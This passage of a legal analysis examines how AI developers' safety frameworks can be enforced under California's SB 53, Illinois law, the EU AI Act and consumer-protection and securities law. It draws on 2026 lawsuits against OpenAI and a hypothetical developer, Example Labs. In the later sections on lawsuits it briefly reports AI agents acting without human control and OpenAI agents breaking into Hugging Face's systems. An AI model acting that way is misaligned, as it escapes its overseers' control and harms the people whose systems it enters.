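Illinois has gone further on verification. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed on 6 July 2026, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor judges each company against the company's own standards (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026). An audit could establish whether Example Labs tested every model, but a company that promised very little would pass easily.

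The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its framework and audit requirements begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Until 2028, outsiders will depend mostly on what a developer publishes, whistleblowers and state investigators to learn whether the developer has followed its framework.

Lawyers disagree about how well the three laws fit together. Levi and colleagues see an emerging patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine considers the laws harmonised enough to act as a national standard in practice. The second view is probably more accurate for a company writing its framework, because it can use much the same text in all three states. The differences between the laws will matter when something goes wrong and the company has to deal with several enforcers and deadlines.

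### Whether federal law overrides the states

Under the US Constitution, valid federal law displaces, or "preempts", conflicting state law. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it, or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government.

As of early December 2026, no federal statute has overridden the three state laws. Congress considered including a ban on state AI regulation in a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove it. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order directs federal agencies and cannot by itself repeal a state statute. Companies have to obey a state law unless Congress overrides it or a court blocks it.

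The companies' September accord with Trump does not preempt state law either, because it is not a law. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reported on 18 November that California was recommending more AI safety legislation to close a federal oversight "gap", so the state evidently doesn't think the federal government has taken over the field.

SB 53 also lets a developer choose to follow a federal incident-reporting standard instead of California's rules. The Office of Emergency Services may approve a federal law, regulation or guidance document for this purpose if it is at least as strict as those rules. Once a developer declares that it will follow the approved standard, failing to meet it violates California law, even if the standard comes from federal guidance that is not otherwise binding.

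### The European route

The European Union's AI Act instead places safety duties directly on the providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, whatever is in their frameworks. These providers must test their models, assess and reduce "systemic" risks (risks serious enough to affect the EU as a whole), keep the models secure and report serious incidents.

The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of California's figure. It has no revenue threshold. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the compute threshold, or of learning that it will, and can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are comparable.

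The voluntary part is the code of practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025. A developer that signs its safety chapter agrees to write a safety framework, implement it, keep it up to date and give it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The developer can then use the code to show that it complies with the Act. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta declined to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

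A company that doesn't sign the code has the same duties under the Act but must show the Commission that it meets them by some other adequate means. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggests that such a company compare its own measures with those in the code and explain any gaps. It also warns non-signers to expect more requests for information. A company that refuses to sign therefore avoids the code's particular procedures but must justify its safety measures without an agreed template.

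A signatory's breach of its own framework is strong evidence of a problem but not automatically an offence, because the code is not law. The Commission can fine a provider for breaching the Act or obstructing its supervision. A developer that missed one of its own deadlines could still argue that it had managed the risk adequately in another way. Under SB 53, the same developer would have failed to comply with its framework, and its alternative measures would mainly affect the severity of the violation.

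The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for the first year. During that time, according to the Commission, the AI Office held technical discussions with providers about their practices. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models, order a provider to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A Commission implementing regulation also lets it request source code and appoint independent experts to test a model. The Commission can therefore examine the model itself, rather than only compare a company's behaviour with its framework.

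The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 providers, according to GRIP's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*. The Act requires each request to state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline. A request doesn't mean that the Commission suspects a breach, but the Commission can fine a company that supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. A company therefore takes more risk when it describes its safety testing in a reply to the AI Office than when it publishes the same description on its website, where it might have passed as marketing.

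The Act also lets the Commission turn a voluntary commitment directly into a legal duty. If the Commission has serious, well-founded concerns about a systemic risk, it may open a structured dialogue with the provider before ordering any measures. If the provider offers to take steps against the risk, the Commission can make that offer binding by a formal decision and close the matter. The provider should word its offer carefully, because it cannot later withdraw the commitment by amending its framework.

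### What the compute lines miss

Outsiders can't tell whether these laws cover a model unless they know roughly how much computation went into it, and developers rarely publish that figure. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, and that public estimates have typically been too high. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* that many of the models used far less than that.

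If Kaplan counted operations as SB 53 does, most of Anthropic's 2026 models are not frontier models under California law, even though some of them were among the most capable in the world when they came out. SB 53 would not require Anthropic to publish a risk report when it released one of these models, and the law's requirement that Anthropic comply with its own framework would probably not cover them either.

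The disclosure narrows the set of models that California can check, but the Act may still cover Anthropic. A developer is covered if it has trained, or started to train, even one model above the line, and "most" suggests that some of Anthropic's models are above it. If so, Anthropic must keep a framework for those models and must not make materially false statements about its compliance.

How a developer counts training compute could also decide a close case. California's SB 53 adds later rounds of training to the original run, so a company cannot stay under the threshold by splitting training into stages. The statute doesn't mention compute used by a large model to generate training data for a small one, so it is less clear whether that counts. The preamble to the EU's AI Act does count synthetic data generation, so the same model could have a higher total under EU law than under California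 law.

A more basic difficulty is that pre-training loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, can rank models' capabilities in the wrong order. Kaplan showed this in response to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist to limit AI development by that measure. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model (0.876 against 0.902, where lower is better) but scored 137 on Anthropic's version of a general capability index, while o3 scored 149. A limit on loss would therefore have applied to GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

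The legal thresholds count operations, including those used in later training, so they avoid part of this problem. But they measure the computation used to train a model rather than what the model can do. As developers learn to get more capability from each operation, more of their best models could fall below California's threshold. Europe's lower threshold leaves more margin, and the Commission can designate smaller models without new legislation.

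### Testing Example Labs

Example Labs' revenue of $3 billion is six times California's threshold, and Model One is above the compute line. The company is therefore a large frontier developer and must have a framework. Its two models are in different positions:

| Model | Operations | California: more than 10<sup>26</sup> | EU: more than 10<sup>25</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model One | 3×10<sup>26</sup> | Covered, at 3 times the line | Covered, at 30 times the line |
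| Model Two | 6×10<sup>25</sup> | Not covered, at 60% of the line | Covered, at 6 times the line |

If the company released Model One without testing whether it could help with biological weapons, the company would violate clause 1 and therefore SB 53. The Attorney General would need to prove only that the company promised the test in its framework and didn't run it.

Skipping the test on Model Two is harder to classify. The Attorney General could argue that clause 1 covers "every model" and that the Act penalises a developer that fails to comply with its own framework. Example Labs would answer that the Act requires a framework only for frontier models and defines catastrophic risk in terms of them, so it doesn't cover a promise about a smaller model. The company's reading fits the definitions better, though no court has decided the point. Example Labs could no longer rely on this argument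 if it trained Model Two for more than another 4×10<sup>25</sup> operations, because the total would then exceed 10<sup>26</sup> and make it a frontier model.

If Example Labs offers Model Two in the EU, it has to assess and reduce the model's systemic risks there, whether or not it wrote clause 1. It might partly explain its decision not to repeat the biological tests by pointing out that Model One passed them, but the Commission could ask for the evidence and run its own tests on Model Two.

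SB 53 adds little legal force to clause 2, which is puffery, but it adds more to clause 3. If Model One reached threshold T and the other leading developers paused, Example Labs would be legally required to pause because it had promised to. If the company had never worked out what T was, it might already be violating the statute, which requires its framework to describe how it defines and assesses its thresholds.

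Clause 4 still applies, subject to conditions. Example Labs could still delete clause 1 on Monday and release an untested frontier model on Tuesday, but it would have to publish the new framework with a justification within 30 days. It also could not claim, in the report it published with the model, to have run tests that it hadn't. If it left the old framework on its website in the meantime, the Attorney General could argue that this was a misleading statement about what the company was doing. In the EU, Example Labs would still have to assess the model's risks.

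## Testing safety claims under consumer protection law

Consumer protection law has no threshold for revenue or computing power, so it can apply to Example Labs' promise to test "every model" even for Model Two, which is probably too small to be covered by California's SB 53. But an enforcer first has to show that the promise was a claim to customers, which may be hard because a safety framework is not a typical advertisement.

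In the United States the main rule is Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The FTC can charge a company with deception over what it tells people, unfairness over the harm it does them, or both. *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"* (2023), a law firm's commentary, notes that the states have nearly identical powers under their own statutes. In 2026 state attorneys general, not the FTC, sued OpenAI.

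### What the FTC has to prove

Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement on deception, which courts still use, the agency has to show that a company made a material representation or omission that was likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances.

A representation can be express or implied. A company that says it tests every model makes an express claim. If it puts a "safety tested" badge next to a new model's name, it implies that this model passed. The FTC considers the net impression a statement leaves on an ordinary consumer, so a qualification in a footnote may not correct a misleading headline. It is enough that the statement would mislead a significant minority of reasonable consumers. When a company aims a statement at a particular group, such as teenagers, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would understand it.

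A factual claim about a product implies that the company had a reasonable basis for making it. In 2024 the FTC accused DoNotPay, which sold a chatbot as "the world's first robot lawyer", of never testing whether the chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer, and DoNotPay settled. By the same logic, an AI developer that advertises its safeguards as effective needs evidence of this before it publishes the claim.

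Materiality is probably the hardest element to prove for a safety framework. A claim is material if it is likely to affect a consumer's choice or conduct, even if it isn't the main reason for buying. The FTC presumes that express claims and claims about health or safety are material, though the company can rebut this with evidence. In the 1980s Kraft advertised that each of its cheese slices took five ounces of milk to make, which implied more calcium than the slices contained. Kraft argued that calcium mattered little to buyers. A federal appeals court upheld the FTC's order against Kraft in 1992, partly because many buyers in a survey had called calcium important.

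The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. Section 5 is meant to stop misleading practices, and an honest mistake can mislead customers as much as a lie can. In 1934, the Supreme Court said that lumber companies selling yellow pine as "California white pine" could not keep benefiting from the misleading name, even if they had started using it innocently. A developer's good faith is therefore a weaker defense under Section 5 than under SB 53, which excuses false statements that were both sincere and reasonable.

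The FTC also does not have to find a customer who believed the claim and acted on it. It only needs to show that the claim was likely to mislead and would matter to a reasonable customer, so it can step in before anyone has lost money. The second requirement, materiality, partly serves the same purpose as reliance in a private lawsuit, where the claim must have mattered to a particular customer.

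### When a practice is unfair

A practice can be unfair under the FTC Act even if the company made no statements. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

The best-known example from computer security is the FTC's case against the hotel group Wyndham. According to the FTC, hackers broke into Wyndham's systems three times in 2008 and 2009 and took the payment-card details of more than 619,000 guests. The FTC claimed that Wyndham's poor security was unfair. In 2015 a federal appeals court let the claim proceed, although no regulation specified which security measures hotels had to use.

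An unfairness claim is better suited to an accident than to a broken promise. A developer that skips a promised test on a harmless model has probably injured nobody. But if an AI agent emptied its users' bank accounts, the FTC could charge the developer with unfairness even if it had never promised to prevent this. The developer's framework would still be useful evidence, because a company that wrote down a precaution evidently knew about the risk and thought the precaution was affordable.

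### What happened to companies that broke voluntary codes

The FTC has often applied the deception test to voluntary codes. Many of the cases concerned Safe Harbor, a programme for transferring Europeans' personal data to the United States, and Privacy Shield, which replaced it in 2016. Joining was voluntary, but companies that joined certified every year to the US Department of Commerce that they followed the programme's privacy principles, and they said so publicly. In another case, GoodRx, a website offering discounts on prescription drugs, had claimed to follow the advertising industry's own code.

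| Company | What it had promised | What the FTC alleged |
|---|---|---|
| Google (2011) | To follow the Safe Harbor principles, including notice and choice before putting personal data to a new use | It used Gmail users' data to launch a social network, Buzz, without proper notice or choice |
| Twelve companies, including three American football teams (2014) | That they held current Safe Harbor certifications | They had let their certifications lapse |
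| Decusoft, Tru Communication and Md7 (2017) | That they had certified under Privacy Shield | None of them had completed the process |
| RagingWire (2019) | That it took part in Privacy Shield and met its requirements | It let its certification lapse, and while it was a member it skipped the required yearly check of its own privacy claims |
| GoodRx (2023) | To follow the Digital Advertising Alliance's principles, which require consent before using health data for advertising | It used customers' health data for advertising without their consent |

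The FTC based its 2014 cases against the twelve companies only on their false claims to hold a current certification, and did not allege that any of them had mishandled data. An AI company that falsely said it had signed the Seoul commitments would be in much the same position. The cases against Google, RagingWire and GoodRx also concerned what the codes required of members, so they are closer to the case of a developer that says it follows a framework and then skips a required test.

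These precedents are weaker than court judgments because all of the companies settled, as happens in most of the FTC's privacy cases, according to the commentary. In the Safe Harbor cases, the European Commission had also accepted the programme partly because the FTC had undertaken to enforce it, so companies knew about the prospect of enforcement when they joined. The FTC gave no similar undertaking for the AI pledges. GoodRx is the better comparison in this respect, because the advertising code was private.

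A July 2023 commentary argued that the FTC could enforce the White House commitments and probably would. It noted that senior people from each company had publicly agreed to them, and that several companies had repeated them on their own websites. Since then, no known FTC case has relied on those commitments.

### Whether a framework is a claim to customers

Few subscribers read a safety framework before they sign up for a chatbot. Few people read privacy policies either, yet the FTC has brought hundreds of cases over them. It can also act on promises a company makes in its terms of service, in a blog post or at a public event.

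The comparison with privacy is imperfect, though, because a privacy policy governs data that the customer is about to hand over. Testing whether a model could help someone build biological weapons protects subscribers and non-subscribers about equally, so a developer could plausibly argue that the test doesn't affect which chatbot people choose.

I don't expect that argument to win every time. Customers care about many things that don't benefit them personally, and the FTC already polices claims that a product is recyclable or made in America. The evidence about AI customers is weaker. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* cites a poll in which 64% of American adults thought AI was developing "too fast", but people who worry about AI may not choose a chatbot based on its developer's tests.

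A case would therefore depend heavily on how the company used its framework. A sentence in a document for researchers is weak evidence of a claim to customers, but it becomes much stronger if the company repeats it on a sign-up page or in a sales pitch to a hospital. The FTC also protects business customers, such as the companies that bought data-centre services from RagingWire, and they are more likely to read such documents before they buy.

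The leading American case on corporate statements outside ordinary advertising is *Kasky v. Nike*. In the 1990s critics accused Nike of buying shoes from Asian factories that mistreated their workers. Nike replied in press releases and in letters to newspapers, university presidents and athletics directors. One claim was that the workers earned on average twice the local minimum wage. Marc Kasky, a Californian activist, sued in 1998 under the state's consumer laws, alleging that Nike's statements were false.

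Nike relied on the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects free speech. Courts protect commercial speech, mainly advertising, less than political debate, and they don't protect false or misleading commercial speech at all. Nike argued that it was taking part in a public debate about globalisation, where the law leaves much more room for honest mistakes.

The California Supreme Court ruled against Nike in 2002 by four votes to three. It held that the statements were commercial speech because Nike was a seller, was addressing likely buyers, and was describing facts about its own business to protect its sales. Nike was also in a good position to check those facts before publishing them. The dissenting judges objected that the ruling handicapped one side of the debate, since Nike could be liable for errors that its critics were far freer to make. The US Supreme Court took the case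 but dismissed it in 2003 without deciding the question. Nike and Kasky then settled, so no court decided whether the statements were false.

An AI developer could argue, like Nike, that its framework is a contribution to public debate, which governments asked it to make. That is a good defense for statements about how dangerous AI might become or what Congress should do, but a poor one for statements about which tests the company ran last month, since the company can easily check such facts about its own product. Even for a statement about tests, the enforcer would have to show under *Kasky* that the company published it at least partly to promote its sales. The ruling binds only California's courts, and judges elsewhere could side with the dissenters.

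### The investigations and lawsuits of 2026

The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). Two weeks later it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which are compulsory requests for documents or testimony. CBS News reported that the agency wanted material on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that it also wanted some of the companies' marketing materials.

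That combination would suit a deception case, because the marketing shows what the companies told customers and the internal records may show whether it was true. The incidents could also support a charge of unfairness. But the FTC can demand documents without accusing a company of a violation. At the start of October, it had not said whether it had found one, and the investigation has no publicly known outcome.

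Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June, makes ten claims, four of them under the state's consumer protection statute. It alleges that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe and reliable while knowing that it could encourage suicide, violence and addiction.

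The safety statements quoted in Florida's complaint against OpenAI are mostly marketing. Waagmeester (2026) reports in *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit* that the complaint opens with a screenshot reading "Built with safety in mind", to which the first numbered paragraph replies, "Not so." Florida also quotes a social media post saying that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" and a web page on which OpenAI calls safety "core to our mission". The line about the mission is probably puffery, but the claim about teenagers is easier to test because "by default" implies that protections are active unless someone turns them off.

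None of these statements comes from a safety framework. Florida mentions OpenAI's Preparedness Framework only as evidence that the company rushed its testing. It alleges that OpenAI evaluated GPT-4o, released in 2024, for one week, although the framework required extensive evaluation by specialists and outside auditors for high-risk systems. Florida also accuses OpenAI of falsely representing that ChatGPT goes through adequate safety testing, but quotes no particular statement when making that charge.

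Florida also made little use of the most testable voluntary promise in its complaint. The state alleges that OpenAI pledged 20% of its computing power to a team working on how to control very advanced AI, then gave the team only 1% to 2%. A court could check those figures against the company's records. But Florida presents the episode as part of Altman's history and does not include the pledge in its list of deceptive statements, perhaps because it would be hard to show that ChatGPT's customers cared how much computing power a research team received.

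The complaint shows how a public enforcer can bring a deception claim without alleging that customers relied on a company's statements. Florida's definition of deception closely follows the FTC's. The state alleges in its fraud claim that customers relied on OpenAI's statements when deciding whether to use ChatGPT, but it does not allege reliance in its separate claim for deceptive practices.

On 28 September, Florida asked for a temporary injunction, a court order that would apply during the case. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) lists the state's requests, including a ban on developing any AI model without independent outside safeguards and approval. The June complaint had not asked for this. The motion quotes OpenAI's own leaders on the dangers of their technology, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks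 judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI*. A company can use such warnings to argue that it did not hide the risks, but an enforcer can also compare them with advertising that made the product sound safe.

A law against deception is a weak basis for requiring outside approval of new models. If OpenAI's advertising is misleading, the obvious remedy is an order to stop or correct it. An unreleased model has not misled any customers, so Florida would need to rely on its claims about unfairness or public nuisance. Tom's Hardware also points out that the statute makes these injunctions "effective throughout the state", which makes it doubtful that a Florida judge could control training elsewhere.

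OpenAI tried to move the case to federal court, but a federal judge returned it to state court. Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* lists both the suit and the motion as under deliberation, and no ruling on either is publicly known.

On 14 October, eight more states sued OpenAI, each in its own state court: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. All eight allege that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe although its design endangered children and other vulnerable people (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026). *Arizona sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety concerns and consumer fraud* (Filips, 2026) reports that Arizona treats even ChatGPT's 13+ app store rating as an implied representation about safety.

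Idaho's theory could matter most for safety frameworks. The state argues that OpenAI misled people into seeing it as "a responsible actor" and that this trust brought it more users and revenue, according to Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI*. Idaho still has to prove that the trust had this effect. If a court accepts that a company's reputation for responsibility affects what customers do, an enforcer could argue that a framework was material because it helped build that reputation, even if few customers had read it.

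The states want civil penalties and court orders barring misleading safety claims, and some want OpenAI to delete children's data. Arkansas also asks the court to halt "testing of advanced AI models until adequate safeguards are implemented", according to Engadget's *Iowa, Nebraska and six other states are suing OpenAI for endangering children*. Taken literally, this order could stop the evaluations that safety frameworks depend on. OpenAI replied that no system is perfect and that it had introduced protections for younger users, Mint reported. No court is known to have ruled on the eight states' allegations.

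Other states have been gathering evidence. New York's attorney general, who is leading an investigation with California's attorney general, has subpoenaed OpenAI for documents on its advertising and its internal policies for AI models, according to ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI's impact on children and vulnerable users*. Those policies could show whether the company followed its framework. California's November lawsuit alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies, so it comes closer to enforcing a framework than Florida's lawsuit does.

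### The European and British rules on codes of conduct

European Union law deals with broken voluntary codes explicitly. Under Article 6(2)(b) of the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, a company misleads consumers if it breaks a commitment in a code of conduct that it has undertaken to follow, provided that:

- the commitment is firm and someone can verify it, so an aspiration is not enough;
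- the company has indicated, in a commercial practice, that the code binds it;
- the breach is likely to make the average consumer take a decision about a purchase that they would not otherwise have taken.

A "commercial practice" must be directly connected with promoting, selling or supplying a product to consumers. A company that mentions a code only in a letter to a minister probably does not meet that condition. The directive also protects only people acting outside their trade or profession, so it would not cover a hospital that bought an AI system.

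The Seoul commitments show how the rule might work. The promise to publish a safety framework before the French summit was firm and had a deadline, and anyone could check whether a signatory had kept it. A signatory that missed the deadline while telling European consumers that the Seoul commitments bound it could have broken the directive, if the breach was likely to affect their decisions. The promise to develop AI responsibly would be too vague for the rule to apply.

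It is less clear whether a framework that one company writes for itself counts as a code. The directive defines a code as an agreement or set of rules for "traders who undertake to be bound" by it, which suggests a document that several companies share. But it also allows a single trader to be responsible for a code.

An enforcer may not need to settle that question, because Article 6 separately forbids false information about a product's risks, the extent of a trader's commitments, and the "results and material features of tests or checks carried out on the product". A false claim to have tested a model fits that wording closely. The directive also bans falsely claiming to have signed a code of conduct, and an enforcer doesn't have to show that the claim affected consumers. That ban would probably cover a developer that falsely claimed to have signed the EU's code of practice for AI.

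Since 27 September 2026, the EU has required companies that advertise their future environmental performance to publish a detailed plan with measurable targets and have an independent expert check it regularly. No equivalent rule covers promises about AI safety, so a developer can advertise a future safety goal without publishing a plan for reaching it.

Britain copied the code-of-conduct rule into its own regulations in 2008 and kept it after leaving the EU. Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, which replaced those regulations in April 2025, breaching a code can still count as a misleading action, and the effect on the average consumer's decisions is still part of the test. The larger change is that the Competition and Markets Authority, Britain's main consumer regulator, can now decide for itself that a company has broken the law. Previously it had to go to court.

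### Testing clauses 1 and 2

Suppose again that Example Labs skipped the test on Model Two, so that clause 1, "We test every model for help with biological weapons before release", was false.

If the clause appeared on the page where Americans subscribe, the FTC would have a good case for deception. The claim is express, an ordinary reader would take "every model" to include Model Two, and the FTC could presume it was material. Example Labs could not defend itself by showing that its engineers honestly thought the test unnecessary. The FTC also would not have to show that any of the five million subscribers had read the clause and paid $20 because of it.

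The company's best answer would be evidence that the promise was not material, such as a survey in which subscribers chose the product for its price and quality and did not care about the tests. That answer would be stronger if the promise appeared only in a long document on a page for researchers. The FTC might then look for other places where the company had repeated it, such as advertisements or sales material for businesses.

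An unfairness claim would be a poor fit unless the FTC could show that Model Two was likely to cause substantial injury. The missing test does not prove that, since the model might have passed it.

If Example Labs also sold subscriptions in the EU, clause 1 would count as firm and verifiable. A regulator could rely on the ban on false information about product tests, which would avoid a dispute over whether the framework is a code of conduct. Like a British regulator, it would still have to show that the claim was likely to affect the average consumer's decision.

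A legal challenge to Clause 2, "We aim to lead the industry in safety", would probably fail everywhere. In the United States the clause is puffery, and under the European and British code rules it is an aspiration. It could still contribute to a misleading net impression if Example Labs printed it above a chart that ranked its models as the safest on the market. The FTC would then ask what evidence the company had for the chart.

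## What private plaintiffs must prove

The FTC can challenge a false safety claim without showing that any customer believed it. A private plaintiff usually has to show that they suffered a loss and connect it to something the company did. That connection is often reliance, meaning that the plaintiff believed a statement and acted on it. Subscribers normally have to prove reliance, while investors can often ask the court to presume it, and people who suffer physical injury may not need to show it.

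### Customers

California's Unfair Competition Law is probably the most useful statute for private suits against AI developers. The state's Attorney General also used it against OpenAI in November. The law forbids business practices that are "unlawful", "unfair" or "fraudulent", and a plaintiff needs to prove only one of the three.

Under California's Unfair Competition Law, a practice is unlawful if it breaks another law, and plaintiffs can often base a claim on a law that gives them no right to sue directly. For example, California's statute on disclosing AI training data has no enforcement clause, but in a commentary, LawAI, a legal research institute, expects the statute to be enforced through the Unfair Competition Law, probably by the Attorney General. A subscriber could try to base a similar claim on SB 53. Only the Attorney General can collect SB 53's penalties, but the subscriber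 would be asking for a refund or an injunction. No reported ruling settles whether such a claim would work.

Judges disagree about what makes a practice unfair. Some weigh its harm against its usefulness, and others ask whether it goes against a public policy based on a specific statute or constitutional provision. A practice is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, even if the company didn't intend to.

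Until 2004, anybody could sue under this law on behalf of the general public, even without having bought the product. Some lawyers used it to extract settlements from small businesses over trivial breaches, so California's voters changed the law. A private plaintiff must now have "lost money or property as a result of" the practice.

The California Supreme Court interpreted the lost-money requirement broadly in *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011). Kwikset had labelled its locks "Made in U.S.A." although some contained foreign parts. The court held by five votes to two that people who would not have bought the locks without the label had lost money, even though the locks worked. A subscriber could make the same argument about a chatbot that works well but whose developer skipped a promised safety test.

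The subscriber would still have to prove reliance. In the *Tobacco II* cases (2009), smokers said that decades of advertising had misled them about the dangers of cigarettes. The same court ruled, four to three, that the lead plaintiff in a class action over misleading statements must have relied on them, but that other class members need not prove they did. The deception must have been a substantial reason for the purchase, but not necessarily the only one. A court can infer reliance if the statement was material, and after a long advertising campaign the plaintiff does not have to identify the particular advertisement.

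A subscriber would probably have to say where they saw the promise in a safety framework and why it mattered to them, because a framework is not much like a decades-long cigarette advertising campaign. That is difficult with a long document that few customers open.

Each plaintiff can also recover only a small sum, because this law lets private plaintiffs recover what the company took from them but not damages. If Example Labs' subscribers would have paid 50 cents a month less without clause 1, each loses $6 a year and all five million together lose $30 million, so only a class action is worth bringing. But many companies' terms of service require customers to bring claims one at a time before a private arbitrator, and American courts generally enforce such terms. The subscribers who sued four AI developers in September 2026 relied on competition law instead, according to The Korea Times'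 *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

### Campaign groups and the suit to freeze AI development

A campaign group has usually bought nothing from the company, so it must prove another kind of loss. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), a doctors' association objected to an insurer's policy on out-of-network referrals. The association said its staff had spent 200 to 250 hours helping doctors deal with the policy. The California Supreme Court held that staff time diverted in this way can count as lost money. A group must have had a genuine mission before the dispute began, and it cannot count hours spent preparing the lawsuit.

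Federal courts are stricter about standing than California's state courts. In a 2024 case about the abortion drug mifepristone, the US Supreme Court held that an organisation cannot create standing for itself by spending money to oppose a defendant's actions. A group with no other injury therefore has good reason to sue in state court in California.

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX from building more capable AI. They say they had to divert resources from other planned work to respond to the danger, according to an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News. Some of them are better placed to make this claim than others. Heat Initiative campaigns for children's safety, so it can plausibly argue that frontier AI diverted it from its usual work. The Alliance for Secure AI already worked on AI risk, so the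 companies may reply that its response was part of its usual work. EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) reports that the complaint describes how a third plaintiff, Irreplaceable Education Fund, shifted resources.

The plaintiffs do not need to prove reliance because they do not accuse the companies of misleading them. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with recent incidents in which AI agents acted without human control, then cites the companies' warnings rather than their promises. These include Sam Altman's remark in 2015 that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world" and Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go very badly. The plaintiffs agree with the companies about the danger: "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." Unlike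 a deception case, which depends on false statements, this case is stronger if the warnings are true, because they show that the companies knew about the danger.

Nagle reports in *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development* that the suit brings one claim, under the Unfair Competition Law, and argues that the companies are creating a public nuisance. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something the whole community is entitled to, such as public health. The plaintiffs also base their case on three Californian policies, which Athrappully (2026) lists in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*: promoting the safe development of frontier AI, preventing businesses from creating nuisances, and protecting computers from unauthorised access. They also cite a state law that bars developers from arguing in their defence that their AI caused the harm autonomously.

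The complaint calls five practices unlawful, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026):

- using AI to improve AI in a self-reinforcing loop;
- trying to build AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence;
- releasing advanced models that could cause a catastrophe;
- releasing models that break into other people's computers;
- releasing models that their developers may be unable to contain.

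The list does not include breaking a safety commitment. The closest the plaintiffs come to raising this is a remark by their lawyer, Matthew Platkin, quoted by Common Dreams, that the companies "must match their rhetoric with action".

The safety frameworks could still become important evidence. The plaintiffs allege that the companies have "no realistic plan" to prevent harm, and each company's obvious reply is to produce its framework. The plaintiffs could then question whether the framework works and whether the company follows it, citing the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July. The court might examine the frameworks closely even though no one sued over a broken promise.

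The requested order would bar the companies from developing or deploying anything more capable than their best systems on the day of the complaint, and from letting AI systems direct research into more capable ones. The plaintiffs will have trouble getting it. California's legislature considered the same dangers when it passed SB 53, and chose to let developers continue if they published frameworks and followed them. A policy that permits frontier development is weak support for a ban on it. The plaintiffs can answer that SB 53 leaves other legal remedies intact and that nuisance law is much older. Even so, Californian judges can decline to use the Unfair Competition Law to decide complex economic policy questions that they think belong to the legislature. Bot Mutiny found no ruling on the suit as of 13 November, and none has become publicly known since.

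In 2023, plaintiffs in a class action over the personal data used to train ChatGPT asked for a temporary freeze on OpenAI's products, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI sued over data collection practices*. A Hawaii resident came closer to suing over voluntary commitments. He wanted a federal court to make OpenAI follow safety standards it had publicly endorsed, according to his Scientific American article, *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*. OpenAI replied that regulating AI was a "political question" for Congress and the president. A plaintiff in that position must also show a concrete injury of his own, and a fear of AI that he shares with everyone else is not enough.

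### Investors

Investors have two main kinds of claim, and only one of them involves reliance.

The first is fraud under Rule 10b-5, a federal rule that applies to almost any public statement likely to affect a company's share price, which can include a framework on its website. The investor has to prove that the statement was false or misleading about something material, that the company knew this or was reckless about it, and that the investor lost money when the truth came out. The investor must also prove reliance on the statement, which the Supreme Court made much easier to do in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988).

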